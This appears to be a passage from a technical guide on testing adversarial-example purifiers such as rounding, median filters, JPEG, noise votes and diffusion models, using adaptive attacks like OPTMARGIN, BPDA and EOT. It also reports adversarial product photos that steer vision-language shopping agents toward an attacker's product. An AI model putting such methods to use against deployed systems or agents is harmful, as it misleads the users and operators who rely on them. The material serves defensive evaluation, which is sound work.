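With κ = 0, each offset copy only has to be barely misclassified. The offsets still push the example itself further past the boundary, because if it were only just past, some of its copies would be back on the correct side. The offsets stay fixed throughout the attack, which keeps the optimisation stable but lets the attack fit those particular 20 points. The defence draws fresh random points, so it is a fair check on the resulting examples.

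The noise vote described earlier, from He and colleagues, is region classification with 100 points and Cao's values of $r$. It gave these results on 100 images from each dataset:

| Examples | MNIST: distortion (RMS) | MNIST: accuracy of the vote | CIFAR-10: distortion (RMS levels) | CIFAR-10: accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 99% | 0 | 93% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.0732 | 95% | 0.824 | 71% |
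| OPTMARGIN | 0.158 | 1% | 1.13 | 5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 40 | 0.214 | not tested | 2.86 | not tested |
| FGSM | 0.219 | 16% | 8.00 | 16% |

Without the vote, the classifiers correctly labeled 9% of the FGSM examples on MNIST and 17% on CIFAR-10, so the vote recovered hardly any of the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, OPTMARGIN reduced accuracy more than FGSM did, with a seventh of the distortion.

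On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, OPTMARGIN cut the vote's accuracy from 79% to 5% while raising the average distortion by only about 7%, from 3.83 to 4.08 levels. A change slightly longer than the minimum was therefore enough to defeat a defence with a 79% recovery rate.

Treating the boundary as flat gives a rough estimate of how far past it the attack must go to withstand the offsets. An offset of RMS size $\varepsilon$ typically moves the image about $\varepsilon$ towards or away from the boundary, and the largest movement towards the boundary among 19 such offsets averages about $1.8\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the attack must therefore go about 0.058 past the boundary. The average $L_2$ distortion on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.067 on the normally trained network and 0.054 on the adversarially trained one, both close to the estimate for such a simple model.

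The model fails on MNIST, where it predicts a rise of about 0.55 and the actual rise was 2.4. The offsets there are 8.4 long in the $L_2$ norm, four times the length of the ordinary adversarial change, and there is no reason to expect the boundary to look flat over that distance.

He and colleagues found that the vote's accuracy fell similarly on 450 ImageNet images, from 64% on κ = 0 examples to 16% on OPTMARGIN examples. The average distortions were about 0.13 and 0.26 levels. Changes this small may be lost when the images are saved in 8-bit format, so an evaluator would have to repeat the comparison on saved images.

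OPTMARGIN's main drawback is computing time, because every step runs 20 copies of the classifier. On the slowest network, it took about 8 minutes per image on a 2016 graphics card. The defender's computation increases even more, since the vote needs 100 classifications where the classifier alone needs one.

### Room or knowledge of the defence

OPTMARGIN changes two things about the Carlini-Wagner attack. It places examples further past the boundary, and it models the defence, since its offset copies imitate the random points in the vote. Either change could explain why the vote fails. Raising κ adds room without modelling the defence, so Cao's experiments help to separate them. The following table shows how much the average distortion rose over the attack on the bare classifier:

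| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One κ for all images, targeted (Cao) | 70% | 100% |
| Smallest successful κ for each image, targeted (Cao) | 32% | 44% |
| The same, untargeted, with DeepFool as an extra option (Cao) | 17% | 73% |
| OPTMARGIN, untargeted (He and colleagues) | 116% | 37% |
| κ = 40, untargeted (He and colleagues) | 192% | 247% |

Placing examples further past the boundary is enough to defeat region classification, because a single κ for all images brought the targeted attack to 100% success on both datasets. Modelling the defence could at most have reduced the distortion the attack needed, and the evidence that it did is mixed. OPTMARGIN needed a smaller increase in distortion than the untargeted κ search on CIFAR-10 but a much larger one on MNIST. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different networks and different numbers of votes.

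Part of OPTMARGIN's distortion on MNIST may come from the size of its offsets. A random change of at most $r$ per pixel has an RMS size of $r/\sqrt{3}$, which is 0.17 on MNIST and 2.9 levels on CIFAR-10. OPTMARGIN's offsets were 1.7 times as large on MNIST and 2.7 times as large on CIFAR-10. Smaller offsets might have beaten the vote with less distortion.

He and colleagues present OPTMARGIN as needing much less distortion than the κ = 40 attack, but the comparison favors OPTMARGIN. They did not run the κ = 40 examples against the vote, and Cao's MNIST attack had already reached 100% success at about half that κ. They acknowledge that intermediate values of κ would reduce the distortion but make the examples somewhat less robust to noise.

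OPTMARGIN's random offsets are a poor model of a median filter or JPEG compression, because these purifiers change an image systematically. If such a purifier fails against OPTMARGIN, it is more likely because the examples lie further past the boundary than because the offsets resemble the purifier's changes. An evaluator who wants to model these purifiers has to include them in the attack.

### Transfer to other networks

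An example "transfers" if it was made for one network and also fools another. Surviving purification is similar, because the classifier with a purifier in front of it is a different function from the bare classifier, and the attacker optimised only against the bare one. Evidence about how κ affects transfer therefore helps predict how κ affects whether examples survive purification.

Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, made adversarial examples on one and tested them on the other. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly from κ = 0 to κ = 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network was trained with defensive distillation, a method intended to resist attacks, the rate did not reach 100% until κ = 40. The κ needed to ensure that an example survives therefore depends on the system it has to fool as well as the network used to make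 it.

In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) measured transfer on CIFAR-10 between ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They trained one group with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and another with Adam, two common rules for updating weights. They counted only images that both networks had labelled correctly.

| Attack | SGD: $L_2$ distortion | SGD: transfer | Adam: $L_2$ distortion | Adam: transfer |
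|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.178 | 3.9% | 0.141 | 3.1% |
| DeepFool | 0.413 | 5.5% | 0.283 | 3.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 0.991 | 82.9% | 0.265 | 25.1% |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 1.409 | 89.9% | 1.430 | 98.2% |

Minimum-norm examples hardly transfer, even between near-identical networks. On the SGD networks, DeepFool's changes were more than twice as large as the κ = 0 changes, but its examples transferred almost as rarely. A larger change doesn't help an example transfer if the attack still stops just past the boundary.

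However, transferring an example to a second network changes the boundary, whereas a light purifier keeps the boundary and moves the image slightly. An example can therefore survive rounding and still fail to transfer.

### Why κ means different things on different networks

The same κ = 30 gave 83% transfer from the SGD networks and 25% from the Adam networks. Reaching a margin of 30 took 5.6 times the κ = 0 distortion on the SGD networks but only 1.9 times on the Adam networks. The logits of the Adam networks apparently change faster with distance, so the same margin leaves examples closer to the boundary, which may explain the lower transfer.

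Two other results support this explanation. PGD examples made on Adam networks transfer very well, so nothing about these networks prevents transfer. When Ravikumar and colleagues tested examples made on one group of networks against the other, success depended mostly on which group the examples were made on. At κ = 30, examples made on SGD networks fooled Adam networks 88% of the time, while examples made on Adam networks fooled SGD networks only 15% of the time.

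Multiplying every logit in the linear example by ten would leave the boundary in place but reduce the overshoot at κ = 5 from 100% to 10%. Defensive distillation produces such differences in scale in practice. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. If margins grow in the same proportion, κ = 20 on the distilled network is equivalent to only κ ≈ 0.24 on the ordinary one.

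Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, question whether κ predicts transfer outside the laboratory. They made 36,000 adversarial examples per task on local networks and sent them to four commercial image-recognition services. A larger logit gap often did not increase transfer, and the gap in softmax probability predicted transfer better. Differences in logit scale between the local networks may have blurred the effect of κ, but those differences would also affect softmax probabilities, so they can't be the whole explanation. The study also found that $L_2$ distortion correlated much more strongly with transfer than $L_\infty$ distortion did, which is more useful to an evaluator.

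Because the meaning of κ depends on the scale of the logits, readers learn little from a result reported only as "the purifier survives κ = 20". The evaluator should also report the distortion and the measured overshoot, which do not depend on that scale.

### Plotting recovery against distortion

A curve of recovery rate against distortion shows how quickly the purifier's benefit disappears as the examples move deeper:

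1. Keep the images that the classifier labels correctly both with and without the purifier, and find their median logit margin $M$.
2. Run the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, $M/8$, $M/4$, $M/2$, $M$ and $2M$. On a linear classifier, an image with margin $M$ would then overshoot by 0%, 12.5%, 25%, 50%, 100% and 200%.
3. Save and filter the examples as in the static test, then measure the distortion and overshoot of each one that remains.
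4. Purify the examples and plot the recovery rate against the median distortion.

Every point on the curve should use the same images. In He and colleagues' experiments on an adversarially trained MNIST network, the κ = 40 attack produced examples for only 28% of images, because the software returns nothing when it can't reach the requested margin, even if it found a weaker example along the way. If the hard images drop out as κ rises, the points on the curve differ in their images as well as their overshoot. The evaluator can restrict the plot to images that have an example at every κ and report how many images this excludes.

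A steep fall in recovery means the purifier depended on the examples being close to the boundary. The overshoot at which recovery drops also gives an estimate of how much of the adversarial change survives purification. Under the flat-boundary model, a purifier that leaves a share $a$ of the change and does nothing else to the image restores the label as long as the overshoot is below $1/a - 1$. If recovery falls by half at an overshoot of 25%, $a$ is about 0.8 for a typical image, so the purifier removes only a fifth of the change. The purified system's boundary is then at most about 25% further than the bare classifier's in the directions the attack chose.

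If recovery stays high as κ increases, either the purifier removes most of the change or the change never got much deeper. Measuring the overshoot distinguishes these cases. If overshoot hardly rises with κ, the values of κ are too small for the network's logits, or the attack isn't converging. If it does rise, the purifier is removing this kind of change well. This happens when an evaluator rounds MNIST digits to black and white, where recovery can stay high over a wide range of κ and then collapse once enough pixels cross the midpoint. The evaluator should therefore keep increasing κ until recovery falls or people no longer recognise the original image, since a wrong label on an unrecognisable image isn't clearly the classifier's mistake. Cao found that many MNIST examples were already unrecognisable as the original digit at κ = 20, including a 2 altered to look like a 9.

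Even a high, flat curve is evidence only about changes that the attacker computed without the purifier. Raising κ does not direct the attack toward patterns that the purifier leaves intact, such as uniform shifts, which pass through a median filter.

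## Repeating the test with the purifier inside the attack

To find changes that a purifier $P$ leaves intact, an attacker has to search on the combined function $f(P(x'))$ rather than on $f$ alone. Tramèr and colleagues likewise advise including any preprocessing step in the attack if at all possible.

A minimum-norm attack on the combined system ends at that system's decision boundary, because a change that lands strictly inside a mislabelled region can still be shortened a little. This holds even for rounding, which isn't continuous. When a pixel crosses a rounding threshold, however, the classifier's input jumps, and the logit margin can go from clearly favouring the true class to clearly favouring another. A large margin is therefore not evidence of a bad attack on a rounded system. The evaluator should instead check closeness to the boundary by bisection, using the combined system's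 labels.

The resulting examples are as fragile as the static ones, but to different processing. If the defender adds a second light filter after the attack, it may well restore many of the labels, for the same reason the first filter did.

### The distortion ratio

Let $d(x)$ be the smallest distortion that changes the bare classifier's label, and $d_P(x)$ the smallest that changes the label after purification. The basic measure of what the purifier gains is

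$$R(x) = \frac{d_P(x)}{d(x)}.$$

If $R$ is 1, the purifier adds no protection against an attacker who knows about it. If $R$ is 3, the attacker has to change the image three times as much as it would without the purifier. If $R$ is below 1, the purifier has made the system easier to fool.

A two-pixel classifier shows how much the result of this test can differ from that of a static one. Its score is $2x_1 - x_2 - 0.4$, and a positive score means the first class. The purifier is a blur that replaces both pixels with their average. The clean image (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.1 with or without the blur. On the bare classifier, the shortest change that reaches the boundary is (−0.04, +0.02), which has length 0.045. The blur turns the attacked image (0.46, 0.52) into (0.49, 0.49), which scores 0.09, so it restores nine tenths of the lost score. An attacker who only lengthened the same change would have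 to make it ten times as long to reach the boundary after the blur. An attacker who accounts for the blur needs only to lower the average, and can do so by darkening both pixels by 0.1. That change has length 0.141, about 3.2 times the length of the shortest change on the bare classifier.

For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a purifier that multiplies the image by a matrix $A$ without altering the clean score, the ratio is

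$$R = \frac{\|w\|_2}{\|A^\top w\|_2} \le \frac{1}{a}, \qquad a = \frac{w \cdot Aw}{\|w\|_2^2},$$

where $a$ is again the share of the static change that survives purification. (Here $a$ is 0.1.) The overshoot at which static recovery collapses therefore gives only an upper limit on the ratio. For a blur that averages fixed blocks of pixels, as this one does, the ratio is exactly $1/\sqrt{a}$.

On a real network nobody knows either distance, so the evaluator divides the distance found by attacking the purified system by the distance found by attacking the bare classifier. Each is an upper bound on the true distance, so their ratio may be above or below the true ratio. A weak attack on the purified system makes it too high, and a weak attack on the bare classifier makes it too low. Overestimation is more likely, because most attacks were built for bare classifiers.

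The comparison should use only images that both systems label correctly when clean, since an image that the purifier itself causes to be misclassified has $d_P = 0$. A median over images is safer than a mean. If the attack fails on some purified images, the evaluator can count their ratios as infinite and still take a median. Dropping those images would exclude the purifier's best cases.

### Rounding and median filters

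Distortions from *Adversarial Example Defenses* allow this calculation for the two main feature squeezers. The researchers ran an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack on the correctly classified images among 100 random test images from each dataset, with and without each purifier. They published average distortions, so the ratios here are ratios of averages:

| Dataset and purifier | Mean $L_2$ distortion | Ratio |
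|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 1.38 | 1 |
| MNIST, 1-bit rounding | 3.86 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, 2-bit rounding | 1.69 | 1.2 |
| MNIST, 3-bit rounding | 1.43 | 1.04 |
| MNIST, 2×2 median | 1.57 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, 3×3 median | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| MNIST, 5×5 median | 0.612 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 0.214 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 3-bit rounding | 0.945 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | 0.205 | 0.96 |

The attack succeeded on every image in every row except 2-bit rounding on MNIST, where it succeeded on 99%.

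On CIFAR-10, the median filter gained nothing. Its ratio of 0.96 isn't evidence of harm either, because rounding MNIST digits to 7 bits, which should hardly matter, also produced 0.96. Yet in Xu and colleagues' static tests, a 2×2 median filter gave the correct label for more than 80% of minimum-norm examples on CIFAR-10. That recovery rate was high because the attack didn't match the system under test. Each change to an image was computed for the network without the filter. The filter disrupts that particular change, but the network is about as sensitive to other changes that pass through the filter and are no larger than the original.

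The 5×5 filter more than halved the distortion the attack needed on MNIST, probably because a window that large deletes even strokes two pixels wide from the clean digit. The purified digit then starts much closer to the boundary, so less distortion is enough to cross it.

Rounding looks like the exception, with a ratio of 4.4 on CIFAR-10, but the attack on it was weak. A median filter passes on a usable gradient, because its output follows whichever pixel value is in the middle. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a small enough change to a pixel doesn't change the rounded value. The researchers therefore ran the optimiser on the network without rounding and checked after each step whether the network mislabelled the rounded image. They restarted many times from random perturbations and kept the success with the least distortion, an approach they describe as relying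 on the optimiser "stumbling across" suitable images. The resulting distortion of 0.945 is therefore an upper bound, and there is reason to think it is a loose one. When they attacked a detector that combines the same rounding with the median filter, a seemingly harder task, the average distortion was only 0.601, or 2.8 times the figure without a purifier.

A rough calculation shows how much a better search might gain. On the bare network, a distortion of 0.214 is equivalent to changing each pixel value by about one brightness level. Suppose the classifier is linear with weights of equal size, so that only the total movement in the right direction matters, here 3,072 levels. Rounding to 3 bits puts the permitted values about 36 levels apart. Roughly one pixel value in 36 is a single level short of a threshold in the direction the attacker wants, and moving it by one level moves the rounded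 value by 36. Changing only those 84 or so values gives the same total movement, with an $L_2$ distortion of $\sqrt{84}$ levels instead of $\sqrt{3072}$, about a sixth as much. Rounding would therefore make such a classifier easier to attack. Real networks have unequal weights and aren't linear over jumps of 36 levels, so this doesn't predict how much an attack on one would gain. But an optimiser that ignores the thresholds can't aim for such a change.

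The researchers also searched directly among 3-bit images, which gave an average distortion of 2.32 on CIFAR-10. This figure is high largely because the search returns rounded images, and rounding a clean image to 3 bits already produces a distortion of 2.27. An attacker can instead submit any image that rounds to the same result. Suppose a clean pixel is 0.49. If the adversarial image has 0.429 there, the attacker can leave the pixel alone, because 0.49 rounds to 0.429. If the adversarial image has 0.571, the attacker only has to raise the pixel to just above 0.5. An evaluator who uses this kind of search should move every pixel as close to its clean value as the rounding allows before measuring the distortion.

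Even if 4.4 were the true ratio, a distortion of 0.945 is only about 4 brightness levels per pixel value.

### BPDA: a gradient for steps that have none

A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published a more direct method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Each step of a gradient attack has a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which works back through the same operations to find how each pixel affects the loss. BPDA uses the real purifier in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass.

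For a light purifier the simplest approximation is the identity function, because $P(x)$ is close to $x$. The gradient then becomes

$$\nabla_x f(P(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=P(x)}.$$

The attacker purifies the current image, computes the bare classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies the resulting step to the unpurified image.

The toy classifier labels an image by its brighter pixel, and the purifier here rounds each pixel to the nearest quarter. The image (0.7, 0.4) rounds to (0.75, 0.5), so its label is "left". The true gradient of the combined system is zero, so an ordinary attack never changes the image. BPDA instead uses the gradient at (0.75, 0.5), which darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one. With steps of 0.03, the rounded image becomes (0.5, 0.5) at the third step and (0.5, 0.75) at the eighth, where the label is "right". The loss didn't change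 on the other six steps, so an attack that stops when the loss stalls would have ended before the label changed.

Each BPDA step is only approximately right, so the attack often needs more steps than an ordinary one. The real purifier also has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner put the approximation in both passes, the attack was either completely ineffective or many times less effective, depending on the defence.

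Their results on thermometer encoding show that a poor gradient can make a weak defence look robust. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of bits showing which thresholds it exceeds, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. The designers had built an attack for such inputs, and it left the CIFAR-10 network with 50% accuracy at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. BPDA, with a smooth ramp in place of each threshold, cut accuracy to 1% at half that budget.

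### EOT: averaging over a random purifier

A purifier that adds noise or crops at random gives a different gradient on each draw. A step that follows one draw may be useless against the next. Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, attacks the average output instead. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)),$$

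where $t_1, \dots, t_k$ are independent draws of the purifier. Averaging shrinks the random part of the gradient by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. If that part is three times as large as the common part on a single draw, 30 draws reduce it to about half the common part. For a purifier that is random and also has no useful gradient, the attacker computes a BPDA gradient on each draw and averages those.

The attack should use new random draws of the purifier at every step. In Xie and colleagues' static tests, random resizing restored nearly every label. They also tested it against an attack that used a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left Inception-v3 with 32.8% accuracy, and judged that an attack over many more patterns would be computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then ran EOT over the whole range of patterns and reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, even though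 they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws.

Judging whether an attack succeeded also takes several draws from the random purifier $T$. *Stochastic Security* (2020) treats the averaged classifier $\mathbb{E}[f(T(x))]$ as the target of the test and notes that attackers and defenders typically approximate it with 10 to 30 draws. It recommends declaring success only after enough draws to approximate the average accurately, because a single wrong label can be luck. If the system mislabels an image on 10% of draws, an attack that stops at the first wrong label in 100 tries will almost certainly be counted as a success, even if it never changes the image.

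The distortion ratio of a random purifier depends on this choice too. Near a flat boundary, Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ does not move the majority-vote boundary, so the ratio is 1. If the attacker wants the wrong label on nine draws out of ten, the example has to go $1.28\sigma$ past the boundary, and the ratio is $1 + 1.28\sigma/d$. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $d = 0.214$, that is 1.06. Curvature raises the ratio. For example, the noise votes tested earlier have a ratio of about 1.4 on CIFAR-10, calculated from the increases in distortion that Cao and OPTMARGIN needed.

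Randomness itself may add little robustness. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compares several randomised defences with deterministic versions of the same designs and finds similar or equal robustness to PGD. An evaluator can therefore fix the noise and attack the deterministic version first. That attack takes less compute and is much easier to debug, but the published system still needs its own test.

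### Published purifiers under these attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied the two tools to five transformations that Chuan Guo and colleagues had tested on ImageNet in 2018. They used EOT for random cropping and rescaling, and BPDA with the identity for rounding and JPEG compression. The two strongest defences needed both tools because they were random and non-differentiable. One drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly, and the other rebuilds the image from patches of clean images. Attacks made without knowledge of the defence had left the strongest transformations with more than 60% accuracy. The new attack reduced the strongest one's accuracy to 0% at the smallest distortion Guo and colleagues had considered, and made the model predict a randomly chosen target class every time.

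Pixel deflection also failed this test. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), Prakash and colleagues replace randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooth the image with a denoiser, which they describe as an effective defence against state-of-the-art attacks. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), Athalye and Carlini attacked it using PGD, with BPDA for the pixel replacement. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, which is tighter than the original paper had considered. Targeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time, where success meant that the image received the target label on nine out of ten draws.

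The same note describes an attack on a purifier that needed neither tool. The purifier was a trained denoising network, differentiable and not random, so Athalye and Carlini ran PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, and accuracy again fell to 0%. The denoiser's designers had claimed security only against attackers unaware of it. Athalye and Carlini reply that Carlini and Wagner had earlier defined this attacker as an extremely weak one, to show that some defences fail even then. Many published schemes already withstand such an attacker.

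Random transformations have also failed as a defense outside classification. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tests networks that label every pixel of a scene. Random input transformations greatly weakened an iterative attack, but when the researchers added EOT to the attack, the score fell to about that of an undefended network under the original attack.

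Most of these are fixed-budget results, so they don't give a distortion ratio. An accuracy of 0% at 4/255 rules out useful robustness at that budget, but the purifier could still have doubled the minimum distance if that distance was well below 4/255. An evaluator who wants the ratio can use the same gradients to minimize the Carlini-Wagner loss, or run PGD at several budgets and find the smallest one that works on each image.

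### JPEG and noise in front of AI agents

Recent tests use vision-language models, which take both images and text as input and can operate software or robots. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) built web-shop pages with five product photos each and asked an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B to choose a named product. The attacker could change each pixel value in the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255. Changes of that size are easy to see, but two annotators could still recognise the products.

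On 60 pages, the agent's accuracy against attacks computed without the purifier was 40.0% with JPEG at quality 60 and 39.6% with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16/255. An adaptive attack with 60 steps per page, using BPDA for JPEG and two draws per step for noise, reduced accuracy to 8.3% for JPEG and 12.1% for noise. The small sample makes the 95% intervals wide, about 2% to 17% for JPEG and 5% to 20% for noise, but both are well below 40%.

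For the starting figures, Lin and colleagues took the worst result from eight altered photos of each page. They had optimised three of the photos to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. A plain static attack would probably have made both purifiers look better.

Extra computation may also explain part of the fall in accuracy. Without a purifier, the eight photos made the agent pick the attacker's product on 43 of the 60 pages, so its accuracy was at most 28%. The adaptive attack pushed the JPEG system's accuracy well below that. But it started from the earlier attacks and searched further on every page, which would probably have helped against the agent without a purifier too. Running the same 60 extra steps without the purifier would show how much of the drop comes from including JPEG in the attack.

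In two other tests, JPEG kept part of its effect even when the attack included it. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) also alters product images, using APGD within an $L_\infty$ limit. Lin and colleagues report that JPEG at quality 75 cut that attack's success on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, and that optimising through JPEG raised it only to 53.3%. *DRIFT* (2026) disrupts robot-control models with an adversarial patch. JPEG at quality 50 held it to 2% success, and including JPEG in the PGD loop raised that to 28.7%, still far below its success without the defence. The 53.3% and 28.7% figures are better read as lower limits on what an attacker can achieve, because the remaining gaps could mean either that compression removes some of the detail these attacks depend on or that the attacks hadn't converged.

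The attacker doesn't need to know the exact JPEG setting. Lin and colleagues also attacked photographs containing text that the model had to read, with a budget of 8/255. When the images were compressed with JPEG at quality 20 before reaching the model, its accuracy was 66.9% against attacks trained on qualities of 60 to 95. Adding one attack trained on qualities down to 10 lowered accuracy to 57.1%.

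### Recognising an adaptive test that failed

An adaptive attack can fail because the purifier is good or because the attack is bad, and you can't tell which from the accuracy alone. The easiest check is to raise the perturbation budget, which should increase the attack's success rate until it reaches 100%. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no deterministic system can then label images from different classes correctly. If accuracy instead levels off above zero as the budget grows, the attack is too weak.

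Using too few steps also makes a defense look more robust than it is. With 3-bit rounding, a pixel in the middle of its interval has to move by about 0.07 before its rounded value changes. Ten steps of 0.002 move it by at most 0.02, however good the gradient is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to converge. Lin and colleagues first used 60 steps to attack one purifier built on a generative model. When they tripled the steps and added a restart, accuracy on 20 pages fell from 95% to 80%. They didn't repeat this check for JPEG or noise, so the figures of 8.3% and 12.1% may still be too high. The evaluator should keep doubling the number of steps until the result stops changing.

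When an attack on a random purifier is too weak, the usual reason is that it computes each gradient from a single random draw. Stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, was first tested with one gradient step based on one draw. An attack that took many steps, averaged ten draws at each step and corrected for unstable gradients reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. A simple test for this problem is to increase the number of draws per step and see whether the attack succeeds more often.

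*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists other warning signs: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, or an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed the last sign, keeping 80% accuracy against its designers' gradient attack but only 67% against examples made on another network. BPDA later reduced its accuracy to 30%.

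*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) applies such gradient-free checks to nine defences. In the adaptive version, the attacker labels training images by querying the defended system, trains a substitute network on those labels, and attacks the substitute. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network. A substitute is the better choice for testing purifiers that add noise, because attacks that follow the boundary by querying labels may stall when even a little random noise makes those labels inconsistent.

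A test that shows none of these signs can still be wrong. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers now treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases of unusable gradients. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, define six indicators that a program can compute while the attack runs, and a fix for each. They tested them on more than 15 models. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, nearly all of which already had an adaptive evaluation, and needed a different attack for many of them.

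It therefore helps to run several attacks and count an image as robust only if it is still classified correctly under all of them. Two attacks may each leave 30% accuracy but on different images, so accuracy against an attacker who tries both could be as low as zero.

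## Testing purifiers built on generative models

Rounding, filtering and JPEG compression keep most of the picture, and an attacker can exploit whatever they keep. A purifier built on a generative model rebuilds the whole picture, so it replaces much more. These purifiers often withstand attacks that defeat the simpler methods. This may be because they remove more of the adversarial change, or only because they are harder to attack properly.

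### Adding noise and taking it away

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, made diffusion models the usual choice for this job. The first of its two stages adds Gaussian noise to the whole attacked picture:

$$x_\sigma = x' + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Some diffusion models also shrink the picture as they add noise, which is equivalent to only adding noise once the picture is rescaled. In the second stage, a neural network removes the noise. Its designers trained it by adding noise to clean pictures and minimising the squared error of its estimates of the originals. The noise is supposed to mask the adversarial change, and the network then fills in what the noise hid.

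The defender has to choose σ. Take one pattern that pictures contain in varying strength, such as a fine ripple or a broad patch of light, and suppose that its strength across natural pictures follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The estimate with the least squared error is then the noisy strength multiplied by

$$a = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

This is also the share of an adversarial change in that pattern that survives on average, the same $a$ as in the recovery condition. Here is what three patterns keep:

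| Noise σ | Fine detail ($s = 0.05$) | Medium ($s = 0.5$) | Coarse ($s = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 86% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 50% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 6% | 50% |

The picture's content shrinks by the same factor as the attack. A little noise leaves coarse and medium adversarial changes almost intact, and enough noise to remove them also removes the objects. A real diffusion model does better because it also uses the relations between patterns (for instance, an edge usually continues), but it has the same tradeoff.

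The larger an adversarial change is, the more noise it takes to hide it. Suppose an observer knows the clean image and the change δ, and must judge from the noisy image whether δ is present. The best possible guess is right with probability $\Phi(\|\delta\|_2/2\sigma)$. On CIFAR-10, a minimum-norm change has a length of about 0.21, so at σ = 0.25 the observer is right 66% of the time, which is close to chance. A change that uses the full 8/255 budget at every pixel has a length of 1.74, and the observer is right 99.97% of the time. Hiding this larger change equally well would take a σ of about 2, twice the range from black to white. The denoiser doesn't know δ, so it may still remove a change that the observer could detect, but the noise alone wouldn't explain the removal.

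Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked pictures become harder to tell apart as the noise grows. *NADD* points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the rebuilt picture belongs to the original class.

### Many steps, one step and distilled models

A denoising network is trained to minimise squared error, so a single pass gives the average of the clean pictures that could lie behind the noisy one. At high noise, that average is blurry. A many-step purifier such as DiffPure removes a little noise at a time, estimates again after each step, and ends with one sharp picture. With an ideal model and random sampling, the many-step outputs average to the one-step estimate. The extra sharpness is therefore plausible invented detail, and it doesn't by itself remove more of the attack.

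The steps take a lot of computing time. *NADD* reports that DiffPure takes 4.1 seconds to purify one ImageNet picture on an H100 graphics card, using 100 steps. A version by Lee and Kim (2023), which runs the whole process eight times, took 47 seconds.

Consistency models shorten the process to one or a few steps by training a network to jump from any point on the denoising path directly to its end. *DBLP* adapts this idea to purification with a "noise bridge". In training, the noisy end of the path includes an adversarial change computed against a ResNet-50 classifier, and the clean end doesn't, so the network learns to remove the attack along with the noise. The purifier also receives a map of the edges in the attacked picture, which helps it keep fine structure. Purification takes about 0.2 seconds per picture.

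On ImageNet, the distilled purifier's reported accuracy was 78.2% on clean images and 75.6% against a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255. The paper doesn't say whether the attack computed its gradients through the purifier, and there is reason to doubt it. Doubling the budget to 8/255 and the steps to 200 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, to 74.2%. Diff-PGD, an attack that does compute gradients through a diffusion model, reduced accuracy to 63.0% at 8/255 in only 10 steps. The 75.6% and 74.2% figures look more like static results, and even 63.0% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Differentiating through a purifier with so few steps takes little compute, so an evaluator has little reason to leave it out of the attack.

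### Why the identity approximation breaks down

Diffusion purifiers present an attacker with three difficulties. First, their output is random, so an attack has to average its gradients over many draws (EOT). Second, an exact gradient through hundreds of network passes needs the intermediate values of every pass, which can exceed the memory of a graphics card. Third, the usual workaround when a gradient is hard to compute is BPDA with the identity function, but that assumes the purifier hardly changes the picture.

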